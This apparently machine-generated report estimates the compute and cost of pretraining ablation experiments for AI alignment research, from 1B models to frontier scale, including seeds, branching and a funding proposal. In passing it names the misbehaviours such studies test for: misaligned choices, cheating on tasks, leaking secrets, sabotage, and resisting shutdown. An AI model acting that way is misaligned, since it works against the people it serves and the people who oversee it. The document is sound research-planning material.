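A pretraining experiment may need data that doesn't exist yet. Minder and colleagues had a language model write a short reflection for each of 51.4 million documents. This took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice the compute of a 3B training run, or $35,700 at the reference price. The trial version for the 1.7B models covered 10 million documents and took 2,631 GPU-hours, more than three times as long as training one of the models. Scoring the source text for harmful content took only 579 GPU-hours.

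The compute needed to write the reflections depends heavily on which model writes them. Before choosing a mid-sized open model, the team estimated what about ten candidates would need to annotate 102 million documents, the original plan. The estimates ranged from 10,800 to 1.7 million GPU-hours, and the upper end would cost $4.7 million. The reflections can be reused in any number of training runs, so this is a fixed cost of the experiment.

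Changing the recipe partway through a run can also increase the compute it needs. At 3 billion parameters, the versions that received the reflections in midtraining needed 1,900 more GPU-hours than the basic run, an increase of 30%. Most of that extra time went to processing padding, the filler that brings short documents up to a standard length, and the team says that packing the documents together would remove most of it.

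### Who can afford which run

A student can pay for the smallest experiments out of pocket. Each of Korbak and colleagues' 124-million-parameter models would take about 10 A100-hours, based on times Elgaar and Amiri measured at similar sizes, which costs less than $20. Training a 1.7B model on 100 billion tokens costs about as much as a good laptop and takes four days on a server with eight H100s. Old gaming cards are enough for very small models. Elgaar and Amiri trained their 31-million-parameter models mainly on 64 RTX 2080 Tis. Each model took 1,170 GPU-hours, or about 18 hours on all 64 cards.

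Runs that cost about $5,000 to $20,000 suit a university group with a grant or its own hardware. The models of Sam and colleagues, with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, would each take about 4,700 GPU-hours and cost $13,000 at the speed Minder and colleagues reached with the same number of parameters. A group that owns its hardware is still limited by time. A 1B run of 5,700 GPU-hours occupies 16 A100s for 15 days, and compute constraints led Elgaar and Amiri to test only two of their four text orders at that size. The 3B run by Minder and colleagues took 40 hours on 160 GPUs at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, but would take 33 days on an eight-GPU server.

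A single short 7B run costs $54,800, about as much as employing a junior researcher for a year, and an experiment needs several runs. Each would take 104 days on an eight-GPU server, so in practice it requires a cluster. A funded nonprofit or a group with a supercomputer allocation could carry out such an experiment. Geodesic Research, a project of Meridian Cambridge, conducted the study by Tice and colleagues with private support and time on Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol.

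A 7B run at the scale of Olmo 3 would take the same eight-GPU server three years. It needs an institution with hundreds of GPUs and the budget for them, like the Allen Institute for AI, which was building models for general use. The alignment studies of Tice, Minder, Sam and their colleagues all used about 600 billion tokens per model or fewer. With the compute for one Olmo 3 7B, an alignment team could train ten models on 550 billion tokens each, enough to compare several changes to the data and repeat some of the runs with new seeds.

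## What a run costs at 70 billion parameters and at the frontier

Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on as much text as developers normally use takes five to nine million GPU-hours and costs roughly $10 million to $24 million. Companies disclose far less about their strongest models. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Running 10²⁶ FLOP on rented H100s would cost about $190 million if all of it ran at pretraining speed.

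### A step on the way: 32 billion parameters

The whole process for Olmo 3 32B, including post-training, used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, or 1.38 million GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million in 2025. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, it would be $3.8 million.

The main pretraining phase accounts for 977,000 of those hours, or about 70%. A researcher who wanted to test how a change in pretraining data affects a finished assistant would have to repeat midtraining and post-training for every arm, but could skip some of the remaining 30%, such as the search for a good learning rate. An extra arm would cost between $2.7 million and $3.8 million at the October price.

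Training a 32B model would cost less with less text. The 6.9B models of Tice and colleagues were trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, compared with about 170 for Olmo 3 32B. At 80 tokens per parameter, a 32B model needs 2.6 trillion tokens and, by the rule of thumb of 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, about 490,000 GPU-hours. That costs $1.3 million, about as much as training 25 of the 6.9B models. The reason to train the larger model is that the 6.9B models were too weak for tests of behaviour such as sabotage.

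### 70 billion parameters

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 2.2 times as many parameters as Olmo 3 32B and 2.7 times as much training text, so it needs about six times the compute. Scaling up Olmo 3 32B's 977,000 GPU-hours gives a forecast of 5.8 million GPU-hours.

That forecast is close to the actual figures for Apertus, an open model family that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025. Its 70B version was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team estimates that this took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with about six million GPU-hours for the main run. The compute estimate is 7% higher than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP given by 6*ND*, and the difference is about what attention would add.

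Six million GPU-hours is 61 days on the 4,096 GPUs the team used. The team's own realistic figure for such a run is 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That is nearly 50% more, twice the overrun of Olmo 3 32B. Over 90 days, each chip averages about 210 trillion FLOP per second, 21% of its peak. A budget for a run of this size should use the 90-day figure, because a supercomputer allocation also has to cover the time when the machine is slow or down.

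Apertus ran on GH200 chips, which are priced here at the H100 rate of $2.74 per chip-hour, as in the smaller GH200 runs. At that price, the main run costs $16.4 million and the 90-day version costs $24.2 million. At $2 per chip-hour, they cost $12 million and $17.7 million.

Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 lists 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70B version, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb predicts 6.3 million. It is less accurate for the 8B version, predicting 720,000 hours when the card lists 1.46 million. Attention explains part of the gap, and Meta may also have counted work beyond the main run.

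K2-V2 (2025) is a 70B model from LLM360, a project that publishes the data, code and training logs behind its models. It was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which the rule of thumb converts to 5.0 million GPU-hours. Apertus and K2-V2 are the most useful 70B runs for alignment researchers because their training data is public, so a team can remove something from it and retrain.

| Run | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $2.74 |
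|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, main pretraining phase | 5.5T | 0.98M | $2.0M | $2.7M |
| Olmo 3 32B, whole process | about 6T | 1.38M | $2.75M | $3.8M |
| K2-V2 70B (estimated hours) | 12T | 5.0M | $10.1M | $13.8M |
| Apertus 70B, main run | 15T | 6.0M | $12.0M | $16.4M |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15T | 7.0M | $14.0M | $19.2M |
| Apertus 70B, 90 days | 15T | 8.8M | $17.7M | $24.2M |
| DeepSeek-V3, whole process | 14.8T | 2.79M | $5.6M | $7.6M |

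An experiment could use much less text. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 70B model needs 1.4 trillion tokens and about 590,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million at $2 an hour. This is a rough lower limit. At 80 tokens per parameter, the run takes 5.6 trillion tokens and 2.35 million GPU-hours, or $4.7 million at the same price.

Time is as much of an obstacle as money. On the 256 GPUs that Tice and colleagues had, the main Apertus run would take two years and eight months. On Olmo's 1,024 GPUs, it would take eight months, and the 90-day version would take almost exactly a year. An experiment with several arms at this size needs either thousands of chips or years to run.

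### DeepSeek-V3 and the price of a mixture of experts

DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but cost less than half as much to train as Llama 3.1 70B. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as Apertus. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much.

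DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.576 million is the cost of 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. It covers pretraining, an extension to longer texts and a tiny amount of post-training, which together used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. It leaves out earlier research and test runs, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China, with the same peak speed for 16-bit numbers but slower links between chips.

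During pretraining, each H800 averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second, somewhat more than the newer chips in the Apertus run. This was partly because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and wrote communication software for its own cluster. An alignment team that copied the architecture but not the engineering would need more GPU-hours.

A mixture of experts looks like the better choice for an ablation that needs a strong model. DeepSeek-V3 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 70B, and an extra arm using it would cost $7.6 million at the October price, compared with $19.2 million for the Llama run. But the published alignment ablations used ordinary dense models, so a team that switched architecture couldn't be sure whether a new result came from the model's size or its design.

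### What Anthropic disclosed

The frontier means the strongest models in existence at a given time, and the companies that build them normally keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to a chart from OpenAI by publishing a similar one in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It shows how well Anthropic's successive models predicted text at the end of pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records.

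Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media that day and said some models had used considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also said that Anthropic now supports a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ and that the lower threshold would probably cover more Claude models. If so, at least some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used more than 10²⁵. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is only one and a half times as large as the Apertus run.

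The total apparently includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish relayed in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The pretraining part is therefore smaller than 10²⁶, by an amount that Anthropic has not disclosed.

The word "most" allows exceptions, and neither man named them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with larger totals for the Mythos and Fable models and probably for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest released model, so the exceptions may well include the model an alignment researcher would most like to test. The statement also covers only released models. Another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored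 well above Fable 5.2.

Nesov's calculations include a hypothetical 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0. Such figures call for caution because he had earlier guessed the same total for the first Opus 4 models, then cut that estimate considerably after the disclosure. McCandlish said outsiders have generally guessed too high. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, 10²⁶ FLOP is little help in estimating what OpenAI or Google use.

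It is also unclear what counts as one model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results, according to Radar Digital, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. One would expect this pattern if a company improved several releases mainly through more reinforcement learning on the same or a very similar base model. A compute total that leaves out the pretraining of a reused base model understates the compute needed for a new experimental arm with different pretraining data, because that arm must be pretrained from scratch.

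### From 10²⁶ FLOP to dollars

At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 40% of an H100's peak, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 29 days. The run costs $139 million at $2 per H100-hour and $190 million at $2.74.

The assumed speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip is slightly generous. Meta reported that training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.84 million H100-hours, an average of about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 81 million H100-hours and costs $223 million at the October price.

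Reinforcement learning could change the estimate much more. A model generates its attempts one token at a time, and chips run far below their peak during this process. Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another.

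Suppose that half of the 10²⁶ FLOP were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation. Pretraining would take 35 million GPU-hours and reinforcement learning 140 million, for a total of $480 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The $190 million estimate therefore applies only to a 10²⁶ FLOP run that is almost entirely pretraining. With the even split, pretraining would cost half that much, but the whole model would cost about 2.5 times as much.

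For a pretraining ablation, repeating only the pretraining half would cost $95 million. But the researcher usually wants to know how the finished assistant behaves, and reinforcement learning may reduce or remove the effect of the changed data. To find out whether it does, the team would have to repeat the expensive reinforcement learning half too.

Prices are a smaller source of error. Anthropic rents much of its computing as Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, so H100 prices don't apply directly, and large customers negotiate what they pay. OpenAI's spending provides a rough check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing grew from the equivalent of 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million during 2025, a year in which the company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about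 900,000 H100s, or 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year, which works out to about $2 per H100-hour. The low price in these estimates is therefore realistic for a laboratory, at least as of 2025.

However, nobody outside the company could train a model as capable as Claude for $190 million. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which are secret, so an outsider with the same number of GPU-hours and a published recipe would get a weaker model. Only the company can run ablations at its own frontier.

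### What laboratories spend their compute on

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. At that rate, a $190 million run at the 10²⁶ ceiling would cost less than two days' spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

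Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research and development. Its compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the research and development spending goes to work other than the runs that produce released models.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only around a tenth going to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 and the rest to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

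| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These numbers are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model whose compute could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and without its video models the company's final-run share drops to about 12%. The shares are also based on spending. Experiments waste more chip time than a long production run does, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between them, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher.

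Still, the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes. For a laboratory that already trains models it never releases, training one more with some data removed wouldn't be unusual, but the laboratory would have to give that experiment priority over others in its queue.

### How much of it goes to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things that companies should measure and publish, including how they divide their compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier development. Compute is useful for tracking such a slowdown because it is easier to verify than most other inputs to research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

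Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company calls this estimate conservative. It excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. Anthropic also argued that the percentage is a poor measure of effort because safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training.

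That last argument is right about most safety research, but pretraining ablations are an exception and would run into the 6% quickly.

Third-quarter spending of nearly $10 billion is about $760 million a week. If research and development took between half and all of that, a 6% share for safety would be roughly $23 million to $46 million a week.

| One arm | Cost at $2.74 | Time it would use up the whole safety share |
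|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, as in Tice and colleagues | $54,800 | 12 to 24 minutes |
| 70B, main Apertus run | $16.4M | 2.5 to 5 days |
| Frontier, 10²⁶ FLOP | $190M | 4 to 8 weeks |

A frontier laboratory could afford to run even fifty ablations at 7 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it could easily pay for one out of its safety budget every few months. A single frontier-scale arm would use all the compute available to Anthropic's safety researchers for one or two months. In practice, a frontier ablation would have to come out of the general research budget, and the people who set that budget also decide how fast the next model gets finished.

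The count may miss some relevant work. If Anthropic tested a filtered dataset mainly to make a better product, the 6% would exclude that compute even if the filter also made the model safer. Laboratories probably learn a good deal from such tests about how pretraining data affects behaviour, without publishing it.

### Opportunity cost

Besides its rental price, a run has an opportunity cost for the laboratory, because the same chips could have trained the next model, tested other ideas or served customers.

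One way to estimate it is to treat compute as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This estimate assumes that software progress needs both researchers' ideas and compute to test them. An arm that costs $190 million would take about 2% to 4% of Anthropic's research compute for one quarter. Raising the remaining share (96% to 98%) to the power 0.45 gives a loss of 1% to 2% of that quarter's software progress. Even a frontier ablation would therefore delay progress by only about a day or two.

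But chips aren't as interchangeable as the formula assumes. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of them for weeks, linked closely enough to work as one machine, so idle chips scattered across several buildings can't be used for it. A laboratory may have only a few clusters of that kind, and the next model needs them too. If an extra arm occupies one for 29 days and nothing else can replace it, the next model is a month late, which matters far more than $190 million to a company racing its competitors.

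How long such a run delays a company's other work depends on how many large clusters the company has. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025, about 500,000 of them on a single campus in Indiana. A run that occupied 100,000 for a month would have taken at most a tenth of the total, and Anthropic's compute has grown a lot since. The delay therefore looks like a day or two at best and a month at worst.

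Scarce capacity also costs more than average capacity. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.71 per H100-hour. The real price is lower because the deal includes part of the second data centre, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium. At $5.71, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost almost $400 million. A company that pays this much for more chips values an hour on its existing chips at more than $2.74.

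The opportunity cost of these experiments would fall if laboratories slowed down. Nesov refers to a pretraining run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. While a production run waits, an ablation could use its cluster without delaying anything. The same would be true in a coordinated slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's disclosure mentions reserving compute for safety work as one possible measure. If the reserved share were large enough for pretraining, these experiments would not compete with the next model for compute.

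Public supercomputers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Climate scientists and physicists could not use the 4,096 chips that Apertus occupied for two or three months. An allocation committee may well approve that much time for a national language model but refuse it for a second copy trained on a different dataset, even though the electricity bill is the same.

### Cost per arm at each size

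The table below gives a low and a high case for one arm at each size. The low cases use the 2025 price of $2 per GPU-hour, and the high cases use the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74. At October's median advertised price of $3.53, every high case would cost 29% more. The GPU-hours rest on these assumptions:

- **1B:** Both cases use the H100-hours that Seto and colleagues reported for a 1.3-billion-parameter model.
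- **7B:** The low case is the total for each model by Tice and colleagues, including post-training, on GH200s. The high case is Olmo 3 7B at its published speed, plus 25% for the overrun seen at 32 billion parameters and without post-training.
- **70B:** The low case is 80 tokens per parameter at 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, and no team has published such a run. The high case is Apertus over 90 days. Neither includes post-training.
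- **Frontier:** Both cases assume 400 trillion FLOP per second per H100 throughout. The low case is the 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic expects some of its models to exceed, and the high case is the 10²⁶ that most of them stay under. Both totals include reinforcement learning but price it at pretraining speed, which makes them too low if there is much of it. The largest models may exceed the high case.

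None of the figures include failed runs, the preparation of new data, salaries or opportunity cost.

| Model size | Case | Training text or compute | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Low | 100B tokens | 1,000 | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| 1B | High | 720B tokens | 7,000 | $2.74 | $19,200 |
| 7B | Low | 550B tokens | 20,000 | $2.00 | $40,000 |
| 7B | High | 5.9T tokens | 266,000 | $2.74 | $730,000 |
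| 70B | Low | 5.6T tokens | 2.35 million | $2.00 | $4.7 million |
| 70B | High | 15T tokens | 8.8 million | $2.74 | $24.2 million |
| Frontier | Low | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $2.00 | $14 million |
| Frontier | High | 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $2.74 | $190 million |

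## From one run to a controlled experiment: arms, seeds and a worked budget

A controlled experiment costs several times as much as one training run because it requires a comparison model and another model for every change under test. Tice and colleagues compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models in their main experiment: a baseline, a filtered model and two with added synthetic documents. At the reference price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, each model costs $54,800 to train and all four cost $219,200.

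The team would need extra arms to find out whether a tenth as many synthetic documents would be enough or more would help. Three doses of each kind of document, plus the filtered model and the baseline, make eight arms. With three seeds per arm and 15% extra for failed runs, the experiment would cost $1.5 million.

### The total as a formula

For an experiment with one control and *K* altered arms, the GPU cost is

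cost = *p* × [*W* + (1 + *f*) × *S* × (*R* + Σ(1 − *b*ₖ)*R* + (*K* + 1) × *m* × *U*)]

where the sum covers the altered arms and

- *p* is the price of a GPU-hour;
- *W* is the GPU-hours for preparing data;
- *f* is the allowance for failed runs and restarts;
- *S* is the number of pretraining seeds;
- *R* is the GPU-hours for one full pretraining run;
- *b*ₖ is the share of the run that arm *k* has in common with the control;
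- *m* is the number of times each model goes through post-training;
- *U* is the GPU-hours to post-train and evaluate one model.

If every arm has its own data from the first token, every *b* is zero and pretraining takes *S* × (*K* + 1) × *R* hours.

Minder and colleagues compared five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. Three (the ordinary model, the filtered one, and one trained with moral reflections in its text from the start) each needed a full run of 6,300 GPU-hours. The other two received reflections in midtraining and reused the earlier part of an existing run, so each added only about 1,900 GPU-hours. Pretraining therefore took about 22,700 GPU-hours. Preparing the data took about another 13,750, nearly all of it to write the reflections. The total, excluding post-training and evaluation, was about 36,500 GPU-hours, or $100,000, nearly six times the $17,300 for one run.

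Saving money on data preparation can change what an experiment tests. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade 975 documents that their classifier had put in its most severe category. Claude put 2.7% of them in the same category and classed 61% as benign, including source code and safety data sheets. A filtered arm that uses such a classifier loses a good deal of ordinary text along with the harmful text, so any change in the model could come from losing either.

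For small models, post-training and evaluation take little compute compared with pretraining, but every arm needs them, sometimes more than once. Minder and colleagues found that one benefit of their reflections showed up only when the post-training data matched the reflections in style, so a team that tried a single post-training recipe could have missed it.

The allowance for failures is hard to set in advance. In the ten-seed study *PolyPythias*, two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had loss spikes and ended with unusually poor scores. The team tried to predict such outcomes from the statistics of the models' weights, but a reliable forecast needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the run. Dropping a bad run is reasonable, but researchers should base the rule for dropping it on something like loss spikes and set it before anyone looks at the alignment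 results.

### Sharing the early part of a run

Arms that differ only late in training can share the earlier part. The team trains one model, saves checkpoints along the way, and starts each arm from the checkpoint where its data first changes. An arm that forks off after 80% of pretraining takes only a fifth of a run's compute. Suppose a team wants to test one intervention at five points, after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of pretraining. Training each arm from scratch takes five full runs. Forking takes 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 2 runs' worth of compute, plus one run for the shared model, which also serves as the control.

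Tice and colleagues report results for eleven base models, which would have taken about 6 trillion training tokens from scratch. By reusing checkpoints, they needed only about 2.4 trillion, or 40% of that total. The ordinary pretraining run came from the earlier *Deep Ignorance* study. Six other models could start from existing checkpoints, because three received their synthetic documents only in midtraining and three only in a short stretch of continued pretraining after that.

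Borrowing a baseline can make runs differ in unintended ways. The models with synthetic documents throughout were trained on text in a different order from the borrowed model, and Tice and colleagues name this as a possible reason for some differences in capability scores. Minder and colleagues avoided the problem by using matched batches.

Besides the model's weights, a fork also needs the optimiser state, the running averages that the training software keeps for every parameter and has to restore to resume a run smoothly. This makes a checkpoint about six times as large, but storage is cheap. The timing of the fork matters too, because a model learns very little from new text once the learning rate has dropped. Minder and colleagues therefore forked their midtraining arms just before the last 10% of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls to zero.

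Branching saves no compute for the arms most specific to pretraining research, because a model that must never see certain text, or must see it from the beginning, has no earlier training to share. Branching also gives all the forks the same random starting point. Comparisons between them are cleaner because they have the same history up to the fork, but if the shared run was unusual, that affects every arm.

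### A proposal for $772,950

A 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers raise money, gives an unusually detailed budget for such an experiment. The applicants want to use post-training methods in the middle of pretraining, to see whether this instils values more deeply than using them at the end. The four methods are supervised fine-tuning, two forms of preference training, and reinforcement learning with answers that software can check.

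The first stage uses a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The applicants would pause pretraining at five points, apply one of four methods for teaching the model a narrow value, such as a preference for affordable products, and then resume pretraining to the end. A fifth method, ordinary next-token training on documents about the value, serves as a comparison. The second stage repeats the design with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, replacing the narrow value with training data about safe behaviour. The model then goes through full post-training and is tested in situations where it could leak secrets or cheat on a task.

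| H200-hours | 1.7B stage | 3B stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared pretraining runs | 1,700 | 20,000 |
| Applying the alignment methods | 800 | 1,600 |
| Finishing pretraining from the forks | 17,000 | 160,000 |
| Post-training | 360 | 10,210 |
| Evaluation | 590 | 2,950 |
| 15% allowance for failures and tuning | 3,070 | 29,210 |
| **Total, rounded** | **23,500** | **224,000** |

The applicants assume $3 per H200-hour, so 247,500 hours cost $742,500. Another $23,000 pays for about 8 million calls to a commercial model, mostly to grade answers. Storage costs $2,500 and a conference trip $4,950, bringing the total to $772,950. With one pretraining seed instead of two, the project would cost about $390,000.

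With branching, the two shared runs and the forks in the 3B stage use as much compute as 18 full runs, or 180,000 hours. Training every version from scratch would take 42 full runs, or 420,000 hours. Even with this saving, finishing the forks accounts for 82% of the stage's hours before the allowance, while applying the alignment methods being studied accounts for less than 1%.

The applicants allow 10,000 hours for a 3B run on 500 billion tokens, but Minder and colleagues report 6,300 for a run of the same size on comparable chips. At 6,300 hours per run, the project would cost about $543,000. Still, 10,000 hours is a sensible allowance for a team new to this, and it is close to what the rule of thumb of 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour predicts. The 1.7B stage has much less slack, because the applicants allow 850 hours per run and Minder and colleagues needed 790.

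The GPU price could move the total the other way. At the implied November price of $6.88 per H200-hour, the GPU bill would be $1.7 million. On H100s, which are better value for models this small, it would be $678,000 at $2.74 per H100-hour.

The second stage is meant to test whether the *best* method from the first stage survives full post-training, but the budget pays for carrying all four methods forward. Keeping only the winner would cut the hours for finishing the forks from 160,000 to 40,000 and save about $414,000.

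Fixing the other problem would raise the cost. The applicants say they will apply each method with four random seeds, but the budget covers finishing pretraining for only one of them. Finishing all four would add 531,000 hours across both stages, or $1.8 million with the allowance. As budgeted, most of the seeds would measure variation in post-training, which is cheaper to measure than variation in pretraining.

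### The same design at larger sizes

The 3B stage takes 22.4 times as many hours as one of its pretraining runs. If post-training and evaluation grow in proportion to pretraining, the same multiplier holds at any model size. The table below applies it to the cost per arm at each size, using $2 per GPU-hour for the low cases and $2.74 for the high cases. It also gives the cost of the smallest experiment that repeats each arm, which has a control and one altered arm, two seeds each, and the same 15% allowance.

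| Model size | Case | One arm | Control and one arm, two seeds | Full design, one seed | Full design, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Low | $40,000 | $184,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| 7B | High | $730,000 | $3.4 million | $8.2 million | $16.4 million |
| 70B | Low | $4.7 million | $22 million | $53 million | $105 million |
| 70B | High | $24.2 million | $111 million | $271 million | $542 million |
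| Frontier | Low | $14 million | $64 million | $157 million | $314 million |
| Frontier | High | $190 million | $874 million | $2.1 billion | $4.3 billion |

A well-funded nonprofit could afford the full design at 7 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. At 70 billion parameters, it costs as much as a large scientific facility. The most expensive version would cost $4.3 billion, more than 40% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

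The frontier figures are probably too low, because branching saves only pretraining hours. The 3B stage has 42 models, and each needs at least one round of post-training. In the proposal, a round of post-training takes 55 hours, compared with 10,000 for pretraining. But where reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, the 42 rounds of post-training would take more compute than the 18 runs' worth of pretraining.

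In practice, a team would try all 20 variants on small models and scale up only the best one or two. But a small model may barely show the effect, as happened with the timing of Minder and colleagues' reflections, so this approach could discard the variants that matter at the large size.

### How much two identical runs differ

Whether extra seeds are worth the compute depends on how much luck affects the result. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) explains that researchers have to separate the properties of one trained model from those of the procedure that produced it. The project trained 25 copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, with different seeds. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) looked at five of these runs and found that their loss fell at nearly the same rate, although their weights took two distinct paths. The models also differed considerably in gender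 bias and in how well they adapted to new tasks. These differences were not visible in the loss, which is what developers watch during training.

PolyPythias covers models closer to modern ones, with between 14 and 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the way the software shuffled and packed the text. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly consistent across seeds, apart from the two bad runs. Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can therefore have the same score but get different questions right. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot across seeds, although the team suspects that the tests are unreliable.

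Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds to compare the models' predictions directly. For a given context, they took the probabilities that two models assign to every possible next token and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(token) × log[*p*(token) ÷ *q*(token)]

where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the models agree exactly.

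At first all the models give every word almost the same probability. Between about step 16 and step 256 they become more alike, because they all learn how common each word is. They then diverge sharply until about step 2,000 as each begins to use context differently, even though every model's predictions keep improving. After that the larger models slowly grow more alike again, but the smallest never do.

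The convergence is uneven. Models agree well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended up further apart than they were before training. This is a concern for alignment work because text about an AI system deciding whether to let someone shut it down is also rare, so the seed may affect a model's answers there more than on a school science quiz. That is an extrapolation from models of at most 410 million parameters and a sample of 4,662 tokens. Agreement also tended to increase with model size, which counts against the concern.

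### What a single seed can show

Instead of repeating runs, Tice and colleagues relied on research, including PolyPythias, that found training to be surprisingly stable. They tested each model with eight variations of the prompt, so their error bars show how much the answers change with the wording and order of the options, but not how much they would change if the model were trained again from another seed. The stability research gives less support than it seems to, because the PolyPythias models are at least 17 times smaller and the research found stability in average accuracy.

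Some of their results are large enough to hold up despite this. If scores vary from seed to seed with standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation √2 × σ, so a gap of Δ points equals two standard deviations when σ = Δ ÷ 2.8. On their main test, the baseline chose the misaligned option 45% of the time.

| Compared with the baseline | Misaligned choices | Gap | σ at which the gap is only two standard deviations |
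|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 36 points | 13 points |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 14 points | 5 points |
| Documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 6 points | 2 points |

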